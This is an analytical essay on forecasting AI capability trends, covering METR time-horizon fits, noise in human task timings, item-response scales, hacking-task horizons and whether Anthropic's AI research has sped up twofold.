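To find out which curve predicts best, Barry removed one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and predicted the results on the missing family. Leaving out whole families is a fairer test than leaving out single tasks, because a model's result on one task can reveal how it will do on a similar one. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. METR's standard version, which fits a separate slope for each model, did slightly worse.

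Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 models and got the same result. The shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Letting the curve bend with task length improved predictions further, as long as every model shared the same bend. Barry had tried flexible curves fitted separately to each model, but they did not beat the shared slope. A single model's results are apparently too noisy to determine the shape of its curve.

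Using a shared slope shortens the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over 8, and lengthens its 80 percent horizon from about 1.2 hours to 1.6. It also makes trends easier to interpret. If β is the same for every model, the 80 percent horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50 percent horizon, so both have the same doubling time and give the same ranking of models. With separate slopes, an apparent jump in the 50 percent horizon may come partly from an unusually shallow curve.

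A forecaster fitting time horizons should start with a shared slope, then check whether the conclusions change when each model has its own slope. A shared slope assumes that longer tasks reduce the odds of success in the same proportion for every model. If a new training method made models much more reliable on long tasks, a shared slope would hide the change.

### The November 2026 update

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, so horizons above 16 hours no longer depend entirely on extrapolation. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly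 every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original doubling time of seven months.

The horizons of Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra roughly agree with this rate. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and Astra, released seven months later in September, had a horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours. That is 1.7 doublings, or one every four months. But the two values come from different suites, and Costa found that each doubling on METR's first suite corresponded to about 1.2 on its second. If each doubling on the older suite again corresponded to 1.2 on the newest, the models would be 1.4 doublings apart on the older suite, and the doubling time would be almost five months.

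Uncertainty in the human times seems to affect the estimated growth rate of the horizons less than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. METR's statistical model also does not use release dates, so it does not directly force horizons to grow exponentially.

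The update also includes tasks without an automatic check, because research depends partly on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. METR nevertheless rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while the models of a year earlier were clearly below it. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

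OpenAI found a similar gap, reporting in November that its models did worse on real tasks assigned by employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. A working-week horizon therefore applies to well-specified tasks that a program can mark. It does not show that a model could replace a researcher for a week, so by itself it is weak evidence about a threshold for automating AI research. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on tasks without a clear check to remain hard to establish. A forecaster may have to use the time horizon for the checkable part of research and estimate the rest separately.

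### Time horizons for hacking

METR's software horizons cannot substitute for hacking horizons, even though its suite contains some cybersecurity tasks. When METR compared fields in 2025, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A forecaster whose threshold concerns hacking therefore needs a suite of hacking tasks with its own human completion times, such as the one AISI uses.

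As the first section noted, AISI estimated an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's headline figures use 50 percent, so the two are not comparable. An 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a 50 percent horizon of 2.7 hours if the slope is 0.6, or 1.2 hours if it is 0.9. Converting between the two requires the slope fitted to the hacking results, because METR's slope describes a different set of tasks.

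AISI's two estimates of the doubling time, 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, lead to very different forecasts. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. Going from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes 4.9 doublings. Counting from Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025, models would reach an 80 percent horizon of 8 hours around the end of 2028 at the slower rate and in late summer 2027 at the faster one.

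Both dates already look too late. By May 2026, two models had solved nearly all of AISI's six tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. Six tasks are too few to establish an 80 percent success rate, and solving a task at least once is easier than solving it reliably. Still, the results came more than a year before the earlier date.

AISI limits how many tokens a model may process, which keeps models comparable but understates what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model. METR instead checks that the models it tests had enough tokens, so part of any difference between the two organisations' time horizons may come from their different token budgets. To forecast when models will reach a danger threshold, a forecaster should fit one trend at a fixed budget to measure the rate of progress, and use results at the largest budget they can fund to judge how close the newest model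 is to the threshold.

AISI could not calculate a horizon without its limit for the same reason that the last row of the invented example is undefined. If the success curve does not fall over the range of task lengths tested, the data do not show where it would reach 50 percent. To fix this, AISI would need hacking tasks that today's best models often fail, and experts willing to spend days on each task to establish how long it takes. Longer runs or more attempts on the same tasks would not help.

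## Checking that human time tracks difficulty for AI

In METR's formula, every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. If some doublings add little, time horizons can grow tenfold while ability barely changes, and a trend fitted to them will predict later horizons poorly. The models' successes and failures can be used to test this, because they provide a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on human time alone.

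### From human time to difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian start from the shared-slope curve, in which a model's log-odds of success on a task of length t are α − β·log₂ t, where α is the model's ability. They then let the effect of task length vary:

log-odds = α − β·f(log₂ t).

The function f converts human time into difficulty. It cannot fall as tasks get longer, but it can rise faster over some ranges of time than others. The same function applies to all 26 models, so their combined results determine its shape.

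A second version, based on item response theory, allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Each task's difficulty is the value of f at its human time, plus a shift shared by its family of similar tasks, plus a shift of its own. This version also accounts for the similarity between a model's repeated attempts at the same task. If attempts were independent, about 60 percent of model-task pairs would be all successes or all failures, but 83 percent are. The fit therefore gives less weight to pairs with many attempts.

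Because f is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

An invented example shows how this can affect a trend. Suppose each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 32 minutes, where it adds only 0.2. Suppose also that ability rises steadily by one unit every six months.

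| Month | Ability | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 minute |
| 6 | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 12 | 2 | 37 minutes |
| 18 | 3 | 74 minutes |
| 24 | 4 | 2.5 hours |
| 30 | 5 | 4.9 hours |

A forecaster who had only the results from months 6 to 18 would calculate a doubling time of 2.3 months and expect a 16-hour horizon less than nine months later. It would take 22 months, because the horizon doubles only every six months beyond the flat stretch. METR's published horizons show no such burst of growth because METR uses a straight-line conversion, which makes them follow the models' estimated abilities almost exactly. With a bent conversion curve, it is safest to fit the trend to ability and convert to human time only at the end.

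### How much the bend improves predictions

To test the bend on held-out tasks, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each statistical model to four and predicted results in the fifth. They used four measures of predictive accuracy, two covering the whole range of success rates and two focused on the horizons at 50 and 80 percent. They calculated each measure with three ways of weighting the task families. Both versions with a bend predicted results better than the straight shared-slope curve on all 12 combinations of measure and weighting.

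Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The 50 percent horizons of six of these models changed substantially, and some of the revised horizons fell outside METR's original 95 percent intervals. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling the models.

The straight and bent curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the bend gives forecasters little reason to revise those models' horizons. It is, however, a good reason not to infer much from differences in horizon between GPT-4-era models. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, and a model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed at tasks of any given length. Other increases in horizon of similar proportion correspond to much larger gains.

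### Questions for any outside yardstick

Human time is one of many possible yardsticks. The Lexile scale already ties reading ability to an outside measure that is easier to interpret. The general method is to estimate abilities and difficulties from the results, work out how difficulty depends on the yardstick, and report each model's ability as the yardstick value at which it would succeed half the time.

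Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for checking such a scale:

- Do the tasks represent the real work that matters?
- Are one ability per model and one difficulty per task enough?
- Does the yardstick mean the same thing for every task, and have the testers measured it well?
- Does it predict which tasks models find hard?
- Does an equal step on it mean an equal step in difficulty everywhere?

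They call the property in the fourth question predictiveness and the one in the fifth comparability. Their analysis tests only these two and assumes good answers to the other questions. That is a large assumption for a forecast of dangerous capability. METR found, for example, that models did worse on messier tasks, which resemble real work more closely, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

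A scale lacks predictiveness over a range if two models with very different horizons in that range have similar success rates on the same tasks. In the invented example, each unit of ability adds 0.42 to the log-odds of success, which matches a METR slope of 0.6. A model with a 2-minute horizon succeeds on 50 percent of 2-minute tasks, and one with a 32-minute horizon succeeds on 58 percent, so a sixteenfold longer horizon raises success by 8 percentage points. Beyond the flat stretch, a sixteenfold increase in horizon from 32 minutes to 8.5 hours raises success on 32-minute tasks from 50 to 84 percent.

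Those two jumps also show a failure of comparability. Each is four doublings long, so they would look identical on a chart of horizons, but the later one represents five times as much ability. A scale can have this fault and still predict difficulty well overall, which is roughly true of METR's suite.

### Reading the time-to-difficulty plot

Nguyen and Fithian's main diagnostic plot shows each task as a point, with human time on a logarithmic horizontal axis and difficulty for AI on the vertical axis. A curve through the points shows f. The band around the curve shows how much the difficulty of a task from a new family would typically differ from the average difficulty for its human time.

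The steepness of the curve shows how well human time predicts difficulty. The dashed line rises by 0.71 standard deviations of difficulty for each standard deviation of log human time, the slope at which human time would account for half the variation in difficulty (0.71² ≈ 0.5). Human time is a useful guide where the curve is at least as steep as this line. Where the curve is flat and the points are widely scattered, difficulty may be hard to predict from anything, or a different measure may work better.

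If the curve is straight from 30 minutes to 16 hours, a forecaster can treat each doubling of human time in that range as an equal increase in difficulty. If its steepness changes, the doublings aren't comparable, and the forecaster should convert horizons to difficulty before comparing growth rates.

Each point combines AI models' results on a task with the statistical model's prediction for a task of that length. For a long task that no AI model has solved, the prediction largely determines the point's height, so the upper end of the plot can look more orderly than the evidence justifies.

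A second plot shows each model's predicted log-odds of success by release date, with one line for each of seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Widely spaced lines mean that human time separates easy tasks from hard ones. On METR's suite, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes almost touch, while most of the others are far apart.

Neither plot covers the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added, so GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week lies outside the range that Nguyen and Fithian checked. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship stays roughly straight beyond that range. If the plot had another flat stretch, horizons would grow much faster than ability there, while on a steep stretch they would appear to stall even as ability kept rising. A forecaster with task-level results for a longer suite should redraw the plot before extending the trend.

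### Noise in the human times

The times on the horizontal axis also contain errors, which blur the relationship with difficulty. Barry's note for METR estimates the size of these errors from tasks that several people completed. About 80 percent of single timings fall within roughly threefold of the task's true length. Averaging four successful timings narrows that range to a factor of about 1.6 if their errors are independent. METR's estimates for tasks without usable timings are less precise, with 80 percent falling within a factor of four.

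Even when errors in task times are random, the longest recorded times tend to be too high. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks that really take four hours and four that really take 16, and METR has only estimated their lengths. If one estimate in ten is at least four times too high, two of the four-hour tasks will have recorded times of 16 hours or more. About half of the 16-hour tasks, or two more, will too. Half of the tasks recorded at 16 hours or more will then really take four hours, and a model that can do four-hour work will get credit for much longer work.

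As a crude first fix, Barry replaced every recorded time above eight hours with eight hours. This lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by 10 to 15 percent. Some horizons were still above eight hours, so gross overestimates of how long the longest tasks take cannot be the only reason for long horizons.

The other approach was to add more random error to the recorded times, refit the curve, and measure how the horizon changed. Extending that relationship back to zero timing error gives an estimate of the horizon without it. For Claude Opus 4.6, this correction lowered the 50 percent horizon by 36 percent, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. With only private tasks, the reduction was 26 percent. Barry estimates an overall reduction of 25 to 40 percent for METR's standard curve, but stresses that this is tentative. In the simulations, adding about as much error as the data already contain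 sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

With a shared slope, the same correction lowered the Opus 4.6 horizon by only 6 percent, to 7 hours 51 minutes. The correction therefore removes most of the difference between the standard and shared-slope estimates, which is another reason to prefer a shared slope. For models before Opus 4.5, timing noise had little effect on the 50 percent horizon under the standard curve, so correcting only for noise would lower the end of the trend line and lengthen the estimated doubling time.

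Other timing errors push horizons the opposite way. METR averages only successful human attempts, which leaves out people who gave up or ran out of time and might have needed much longer. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent. A forecaster who corrects for random noise but ignores human failures could underestimate horizons.

### Constant errors and growing errors

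The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in human completion times when estimating the trend. This widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14 percent but barely changed the doubling times. But a systematic timing error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

These results are compatible because multiplying every human time by the same number only shifts the trend line up or down. If recorded times are k times the true ones, the logarithm of every horizon is too high by ln k, so the differences between models and the doubling time stay the same. If k grows with task length, those differences are stretched too. The table compares the two kinds of error for four invented models released six months apart.

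| Model | True horizon | Every time 2.3 times too long | Error grows with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 minutes | 35 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Second | 1 hour | 2.3 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Third | 4 hours | 9.2 hours | 7.0 hours |
| Fourth | 16 hours | 36.8 hours | 36.8 hours |
| Doubling time | 3 months | 3 months | 2.5 months |

In both cases the newest model's horizon is 2.3 times too long. Only the growing error makes progress look faster than it is.

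Even a constant error in the task times can shift a forecast date. The error cancels if the threshold is a horizon on tasks from the same suite, timed in the same way. But if the threshold is a real month of expert work, about 160 hours, the true trend in the table reaches it ten months after the fourth model. A forecaster would predict a little over six months using the times with a constant error, and a little over five using the times with a growing error.

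At a doubling time of four months, a factor of 2.3 in the horizon equals almost five months of progress. A 10 percent error in the doubling time would take 12 doublings to have the same effect. So for a threshold only a few doublings away, the level of the newest horizon is the larger concern.

METR's original study of time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), found a shorter doubling time on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's own tasks. The study attributed the difference to SWE-bench Verified's time labels, which underestimated the time for easy tasks more than for hard ones. Because this error varies with task length, it exaggerates the gap between short and long tasks and makes horizons seem to grow too quickly.

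ErnestScribbler identifies a possible bias in the other direction, which can't be tested with the public data. If METR gives harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for hard tasks will be too short relative to those for easy ones. Suppose the people being timed get 20 percent quicker, relative to the typical professional, with every tenfold increase in task length. An apparent doubling time of four months would then actually be about 3.6 months. The stability of doubling times in the reanalysis does not rule this out, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

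### Fields where human time predicts poorly

On METR's software tasks, human time predicts difficulty well overall. In 2025, METR extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, where its data were less detailed and often less reliable. In video understanding, human time and AI success were only weakly correlated, and METR questioned whether a time horizon made sense there. A long video takes a person longer to watch, but a question about it may be no harder for a model than a question about a short one.

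The problem may also affect ordinary office work. Nguyen and Fithian report that a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found that human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant, text-based tasks.

When success barely depends on task length, small changes in success rate produce large changes in the horizon. Suppose a model's horizon is one hour, and its successor succeeds on 55 percent of one-hour tasks instead of 50. With METR's typical slope of 0.6, the horizon rises to 1.4 hours. With a slope of 0.1, it rises to more than seven hours, so a chart of horizons could show very rapid growth when the success rate on one-hour tasks had risen by only five percentage points.

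Even if human time predicts difficulty for AI poorly, a single ability scale is still possible, because item response theory does not require human times. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that a measure other than human time may suit some fields better, such as robotics. Before adopting a threshold in hours for hacking, a forecaster should plot difficulty against expert time on hacking tasks. If the curve is flat near the ability of the best models, the forecaster should keep the trend in units of ability and define the threshold as success on specific hard tasks.

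## Testing whether the straight line comes from the transform

If the best models from five successive half-years score 50, 73.1, 88.1, 95.3 and 98.2 percent on one suite, their log-odds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and progress looks steady. For the same scores, progress appears to slow down under the probit and speed up under −ln(1−p).

| Scale | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
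| Raw percentage points | 23.1 | 15.0 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| Probit | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Log-odds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −ln(1−p) | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.32 |

The slope ratio is the second year's progress divided by the first year's. Adding a constant to a scale or changing its unit doesn't change the ratio, so the rows differ only because the transforms have different shapes. The five models are in the same order in every row because increasing transforms preserve order.

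An analyst can turn any single series of rising scores into an exactly straight line with an increasing transform that assigns the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the scores in turn. A straight line on one suite is therefore evidence of steady progress only if the analyst had a reason for the transform before seeing the trend, such as the suite's difficulty distribution.

Some comparisons of speed don't depend on the choice of scale. If one developer's models went from 50 to 88.1 percent in 12 months and another's took 18, the first developer's models improved 1.5 times as fast on any scale, because both covered the same range. But a claim of acceleration compares an earlier range with a later one, so it needs a unit that means the same in both.

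### The same dispute over school tests

Psychometricians, who design and analyse tests of people, argued about this long before AI benchmarks existed. The Rasch curve, P = σ(θ−b), can also be written as P = A/(A+B), where A = e^θ and B = e^b. Both forms give the same chance of success for every test-taker on every item, so test results can't be evidence for one over the other. But abilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the θ scale become 1, 2.7, 7.4, 20.1 and 54.6 on the A scale, so progress that is linear in θ is exponential in A.

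On the Rasch scale, the gap between two people is the same whether we measure it with an easy item or a hard one, which is an advantage over raw scores. Some defenders of the scale argue from this that it has equal intervals, as a thermometer does. But the A scale has the same property, with a ratio in place of a difference, so the argument does not show that differences in θ are the true amounts of ability.

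Lord (1975), in *The "Ability" Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, used this freedom to stretch the ability scale so that the difficulty of items no longer correlated with their discrimination. The same could be done to the ECI, where benchmarks released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Stretching the upper part of the index by a factor of 1.5 would make the slopes match, but it would also turn a speed-up from about 8 to 15 points a year into one from about 8 to more than 22.

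*The Choice of Scale for Educational Measurement* (Yen, 1986) compared ways of placing children from different grades on one scale. The spread of scores grew from grade to grade on scales built by assuming that ability is normally distributed within each grade, but it shrank on IRT scales, so whether weaker pupils were falling further behind depended on the scale.

Bond and Lang (2013) also found that a trend can depend on the choice of scale. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, they applied order-preserving transforms to reading scores from two American surveys. Plausible transforms reversed the growth of the gap in one survey and greatly reduced that growth in the other.

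### What a second suite can settle

Results from another suite can rule out some transforms. Suppose the first three models in the opening example also take suite B, where every item is harder by two units of log-odds, and score 11.9, 26.9 and 50 percent. The table shows the ratio of the second step to the first on each suite.

| Scale | Original suite | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw percentage points | 0.65 | 1.54 |
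| Probit | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Log-odds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Odds, p/(1−p) | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| −ln(1−p) | 1.31 | 2.04 |

Because the same three models took both suites, a sound scale should show the same pattern of progress on each. Raw percentages fail because they show a slowdown on one suite and a speed-up on the other. The last transform also fails, and the probit nearly passes. Log-odds must pass, because these invented scores come from logistic curves. Plain odds also pass, even though each step on that scale is 2.7 times the one before. More suites can therefore rule out many scales, but we cannot use them to decide whether to call the surviving pattern steady or exponential.

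Real scores are too noisy to rule out many curves. For example, the logistic curve and the clipped straight line fitted Ho and colleagues' benchmark scores almost equally well, partly because the two shapes nearly coincide over most of the useful range. Between pass rates of 20 and 80 percent, a straight line stays within 0.08 of the log-odds, which rise by 2.8 over that range.

Composite indices benefit from this overlap. If every model scores between 20 and 80 percent on some benchmarks, its place on the scale depends little on the choice of curve. The choice matters more when two generations of benchmarks overlap only at the edges, so that models scoring 95 percent on the old benchmarks score 5 percent on the new ones. The analyst then has to work out the relative size of the units from the scores where the curves differ most.

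### From test success to capability

A broader objection is that AI capability has no good y-axis, whichever curve the analyst picks. Getting from a benchmark score to capability takes two inferences. The first is from the score to a model's general tendency to get such questions right, and IRT helps with this. The second is from that tendency to whatever we care about, and we can't learn the shape of that relationship from the benchmark data.

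Hacking shows why the second inference matters. If a model succeeds on 10 percent of attempts, an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts and needs only one to work will succeed 88 percent of the time. Going from 0 to 10 percent may then matter more than going from 50 to 99. For an autopilot, where one failure can be fatal, the last fraction of a percent matters most. Equal steps in log-odds could therefore correspond to very unequal changes in danger or usefulness.

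The objection rules out statements such as "this model is twice as capable as that one", but it weakens a forecast date less. A date requires only a trend that is regular for some lasting reason and a threshold on the same scale, not a true unit of capability. The forecaster mostly doesn't need the second inference if the threshold is a success rate on specified tasks, but has to defend it separately if the threshold is "able to cause a catastrophe".

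### Whether METR's method builds in the exponential

Critics of METR's time-horizon chart argue that its method would turn almost any progress into exponential growth. Their best evidence is that they can roughly reproduce the trend without knowing which tasks each model solved, using only each model's overall accuracy, the list of task lengths and an assumed slope of 0.7 for every model. In their view, once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost bound to continue the trend.

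Replacing the logistic curve does not remove the trend. A METR researcher, speaking personally, instead fitted a straight line in the logarithm of task length and still got exponential growth. Another commenter used local regression, which assumes no overall curve because it estimates the success rate at each task length mainly from tasks of similar length. The intervals widened, but the trend remained similar.

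The fit does not use release dates either, and Nguyen and Fithian regard the exponential growth as an empirical finding. If the models had stopped improving for a year, the horizons would have stayed flat.

The METR researcher's explanation is that the task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and the models' total scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. On METR's suite, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points of score. The spacing of the tasks did not produce the exponential, as an invented example shows. In this example, a suite's tasks run from 1 second to 16 hours, and each model solves every task up to its horizon and none beyond it.

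| Horizon | Score if tasks are evenly spaced in doublings (%) | Score if tasks are evenly spaced in minutes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 74.7 | 6.3 |
| 2 hours | 81.0 | 12.5 |
| 4 hours | 87.4 | 25.0 |
| 8 hours | 93.7 | 50.0 |

The horizons are the same on both suites, but scores rise steadily on the first and double on the second. So the spacing makes exponential growth in horizons appear as a straight line in METR's scores, but it does not create the growth. The exponential trend would have failed if scores on the first suite had risen by about 6 points, then 3, then 1.5 in equal periods, because the horizon would have gained one doubling, then half of one, then a quarter.

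The criticism is partly right. When every model attempts every task, the horizon contains little information beyond the total score, so a straight line in one is not independent evidence for a straight line in the other. The data were also thin, because the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where most frontier progress occurred in 2025. The descriptions of those tasks were public, so a developer could have trained on similar ones.

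The logarithmic axis is also a choice. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that single release added more than all earlier AI progress combined, but measured in doublings it added 1.3, compared with 6.2 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Both descriptions fit the same results, as θ and e^θ do. Robustness checks on the human times don't test this choice. ErnestScribbler found stable doubling times, but measuring progress by doubling time already assumes that doublings are the right unit.

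### A trend that survives without human times

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' Rasch abilities, which their statistical model estimates directly, changing only the scale's zero point and unit. The plot was almost identical to METR's chart of horizons, and visibly closer to it than their own revised horizons, which account for difficulty staying flat across tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian attribute the match to how each estimate is made. A model's ability depends on its results across the whole suite, so a flat stretch in one range of task lengths has little effect on it. METR's formula then converts ability to time with a straight line. If the relationship between time and difficulty had been more strongly curved, the two charts would have diverged. They suggest that METR may be inadvertently estimating ability, and that such an estimate is useful but should not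 be called a time horizon.

The straightness of METR's line therefore does not depend on the human times being right. An analyst who discarded the horizons and plotted ability would draw nearly the same line. But the match is not independent confirmation, because both charts come from the same 228 tasks and assume a logistic curve. It also gives no reason to measure progress in doublings rather than minutes, since raising e to the power of ability would bend both charts in the same way.

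### Evidence that progress has sped up

Epoch AI found that the ECI rose faster from April 2024. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in METR's time horizon also rose by 40 percent in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models.

A second analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, fits several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to each of four measures and compares how well they predict data left out of the fit. Three of the measures show strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the logarithm of METR's 50 percent horizon. Taking the logarithm first matters because, in hours, even a constant doubling time counts as acceleration. A horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every seven months gains about 2.3 hours in the first year and 7.5 in the second.

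The agreement between the ECI and METR's horizons is weaker support than it seems, because both measures changed in composition around the same time. From 2024, the ECI added many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills reasoning models are best at. METR's suite combines very short software tasks with the longer HCAST tasks, and total scores start rising faster at about 25 percent, close to where models move from the short tasks to the longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, even steady progress would make scores rise faster there.

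WeirdML, the fourth measure, showed no acceleration. This exception is unusually relevant because going from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML takes about two and a half years of progress at the ECI's recent pace. A single suite can therefore measure models before and after the change of pace, within the range where the choice of transform matters least. But WeirdML covers one unusual kind of machine-learning work, so its steady trend may be weak evidence about other skills. Reasoning models may have brought a real speed-up that differs between fields.

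### A slope ratio as a safety threshold

Anthropic uses a slope ratio to judge whether AI is accelerating its own research. The company fits two joined straight lines to the trend on its internal version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models, and divides the later slope by the earlier one, according to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why the number has consequences. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Models meet it when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided the increase is plausibly due to automation. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast,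 Mostly Redacted* that METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

METR published its own findings in November, and the Bot Mutiny article *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3.

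Outsiders cannot repeat most of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's conclusion may therefore have stronger support than the published index provides, but a reader who has only the index should treat the ratio as one estimate among several.

We can estimate how much the choice of scale alone could matter. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. At these rates, models gained about 24 points from March 2024 to October 2025 and 29 in the following year. Now suppose that the amount of ability a point represents changes evenly from the bottom of this 53-point range to the top.

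| Size of a top point relative to a bottom point | Corrected ratio of average pace |
|---|---|
| 0.22 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 1.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.6 |
| 1.00 | 1.9 |
| 1.11 | 2.0 |
| 1.25 | 2.1 |

To account for the whole acceleration, the points would have to shrink to less than a quarter of their original size. That is a much larger distortion than the difference between log-odds and probit in the opening example, where the last probit step is 69 percent of the first. But whether the ratio reaches 2 depends on an 11 percent difference in the size of a point, which is smaller than the stretch of about 20 percent that Costa estimated between two METR suites. The scale is therefore not precise enough for a threshold at exactly 2, and Anthropic would do better to act on a range.

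The shape of the fitted trend is a larger worry than the scale. If progress continued at 15 points a year except for a single jump of 7 points, the gain in the year of the jump would be 22 points and the ratio about 1.5, although the underlying pace had not changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview could explain the trend in Anthropic's public models alone. Adding unreleased models makes that explanation hard to maintain and raises the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. When dprkay allowed for both a jump and a change of slope, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 if the change began ten weeks after the jump.

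The benchmarks themselves may also favour Anthropic's newest models. *Over eight months of progress in two* treats the Mythos jump as a possible start of faster progress, but notes that tuning models to internal benchmarks could inflate the jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's may differ because they contain different mixes of coding and mathematics. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower ratio across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. In the first case, part of the apparent acceleration would be Anthropic's scores catching up with its models' true ability.

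Based on all the public figures, a speed-up at Anthropic is more likely than not, but its size is unclear. The figures can't show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, which also depends on what caused the speed-up.

### Running the test

A forecaster should begin by refitting the trend under several transforms, using the counts of solved tasks so that the comparison accounts for sampling error. In the opening example, which has only five scores, a straight line fitted to the probits passes within 2.5 percentage points of every score, and one fitted to −ln(1−p) passes within 7. On a suite of 50 tasks, the standard error of the first score is 7.1 points, so the data don't rule out any of the three transforms. For the first score alone to count against a transform by lying two standard errors from its line, the suite would need about 200 tasks for −ln(1−p) and about 1,600 for the probit.

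The next step is to compare curvature, using either the slope ratio or the squared term in a fitted curve. Correlation is a poor substitute because two scales can be highly correlated and still show opposite results about acceleration. In the opening example, the log-odds correlate at 0.997 with the probits and with −ln(1−p), yet the slope ratios range from 0.78 to 1.32. Likewise, ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, which contain no information about the distances between models.

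If the sign of the curvature changes between transforms, a second suite may help. The forecaster should choose suites on which both earlier and later models score between about 20 and 80 percent, because the transforms nearly agree in that range. Each suite should have scores for models from before and after the supposed change of pace. Otherwise a new suite and new models arrive together, and the forecaster cannot separate their effects using the trend alone. Agreement between suites is more convincing when different teams built them and used different kinds of task.

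The last check compares the ability scale with a quantity that matters in its own right. For hacking, this could be the number of previously unknown serious flaws a model finds on a fixed budget, or the cost of a successful attack on a fixed target. These quantities may not change linearly with ability, but they show whether a bend on the ability scale coincides with a change a security team would notice.

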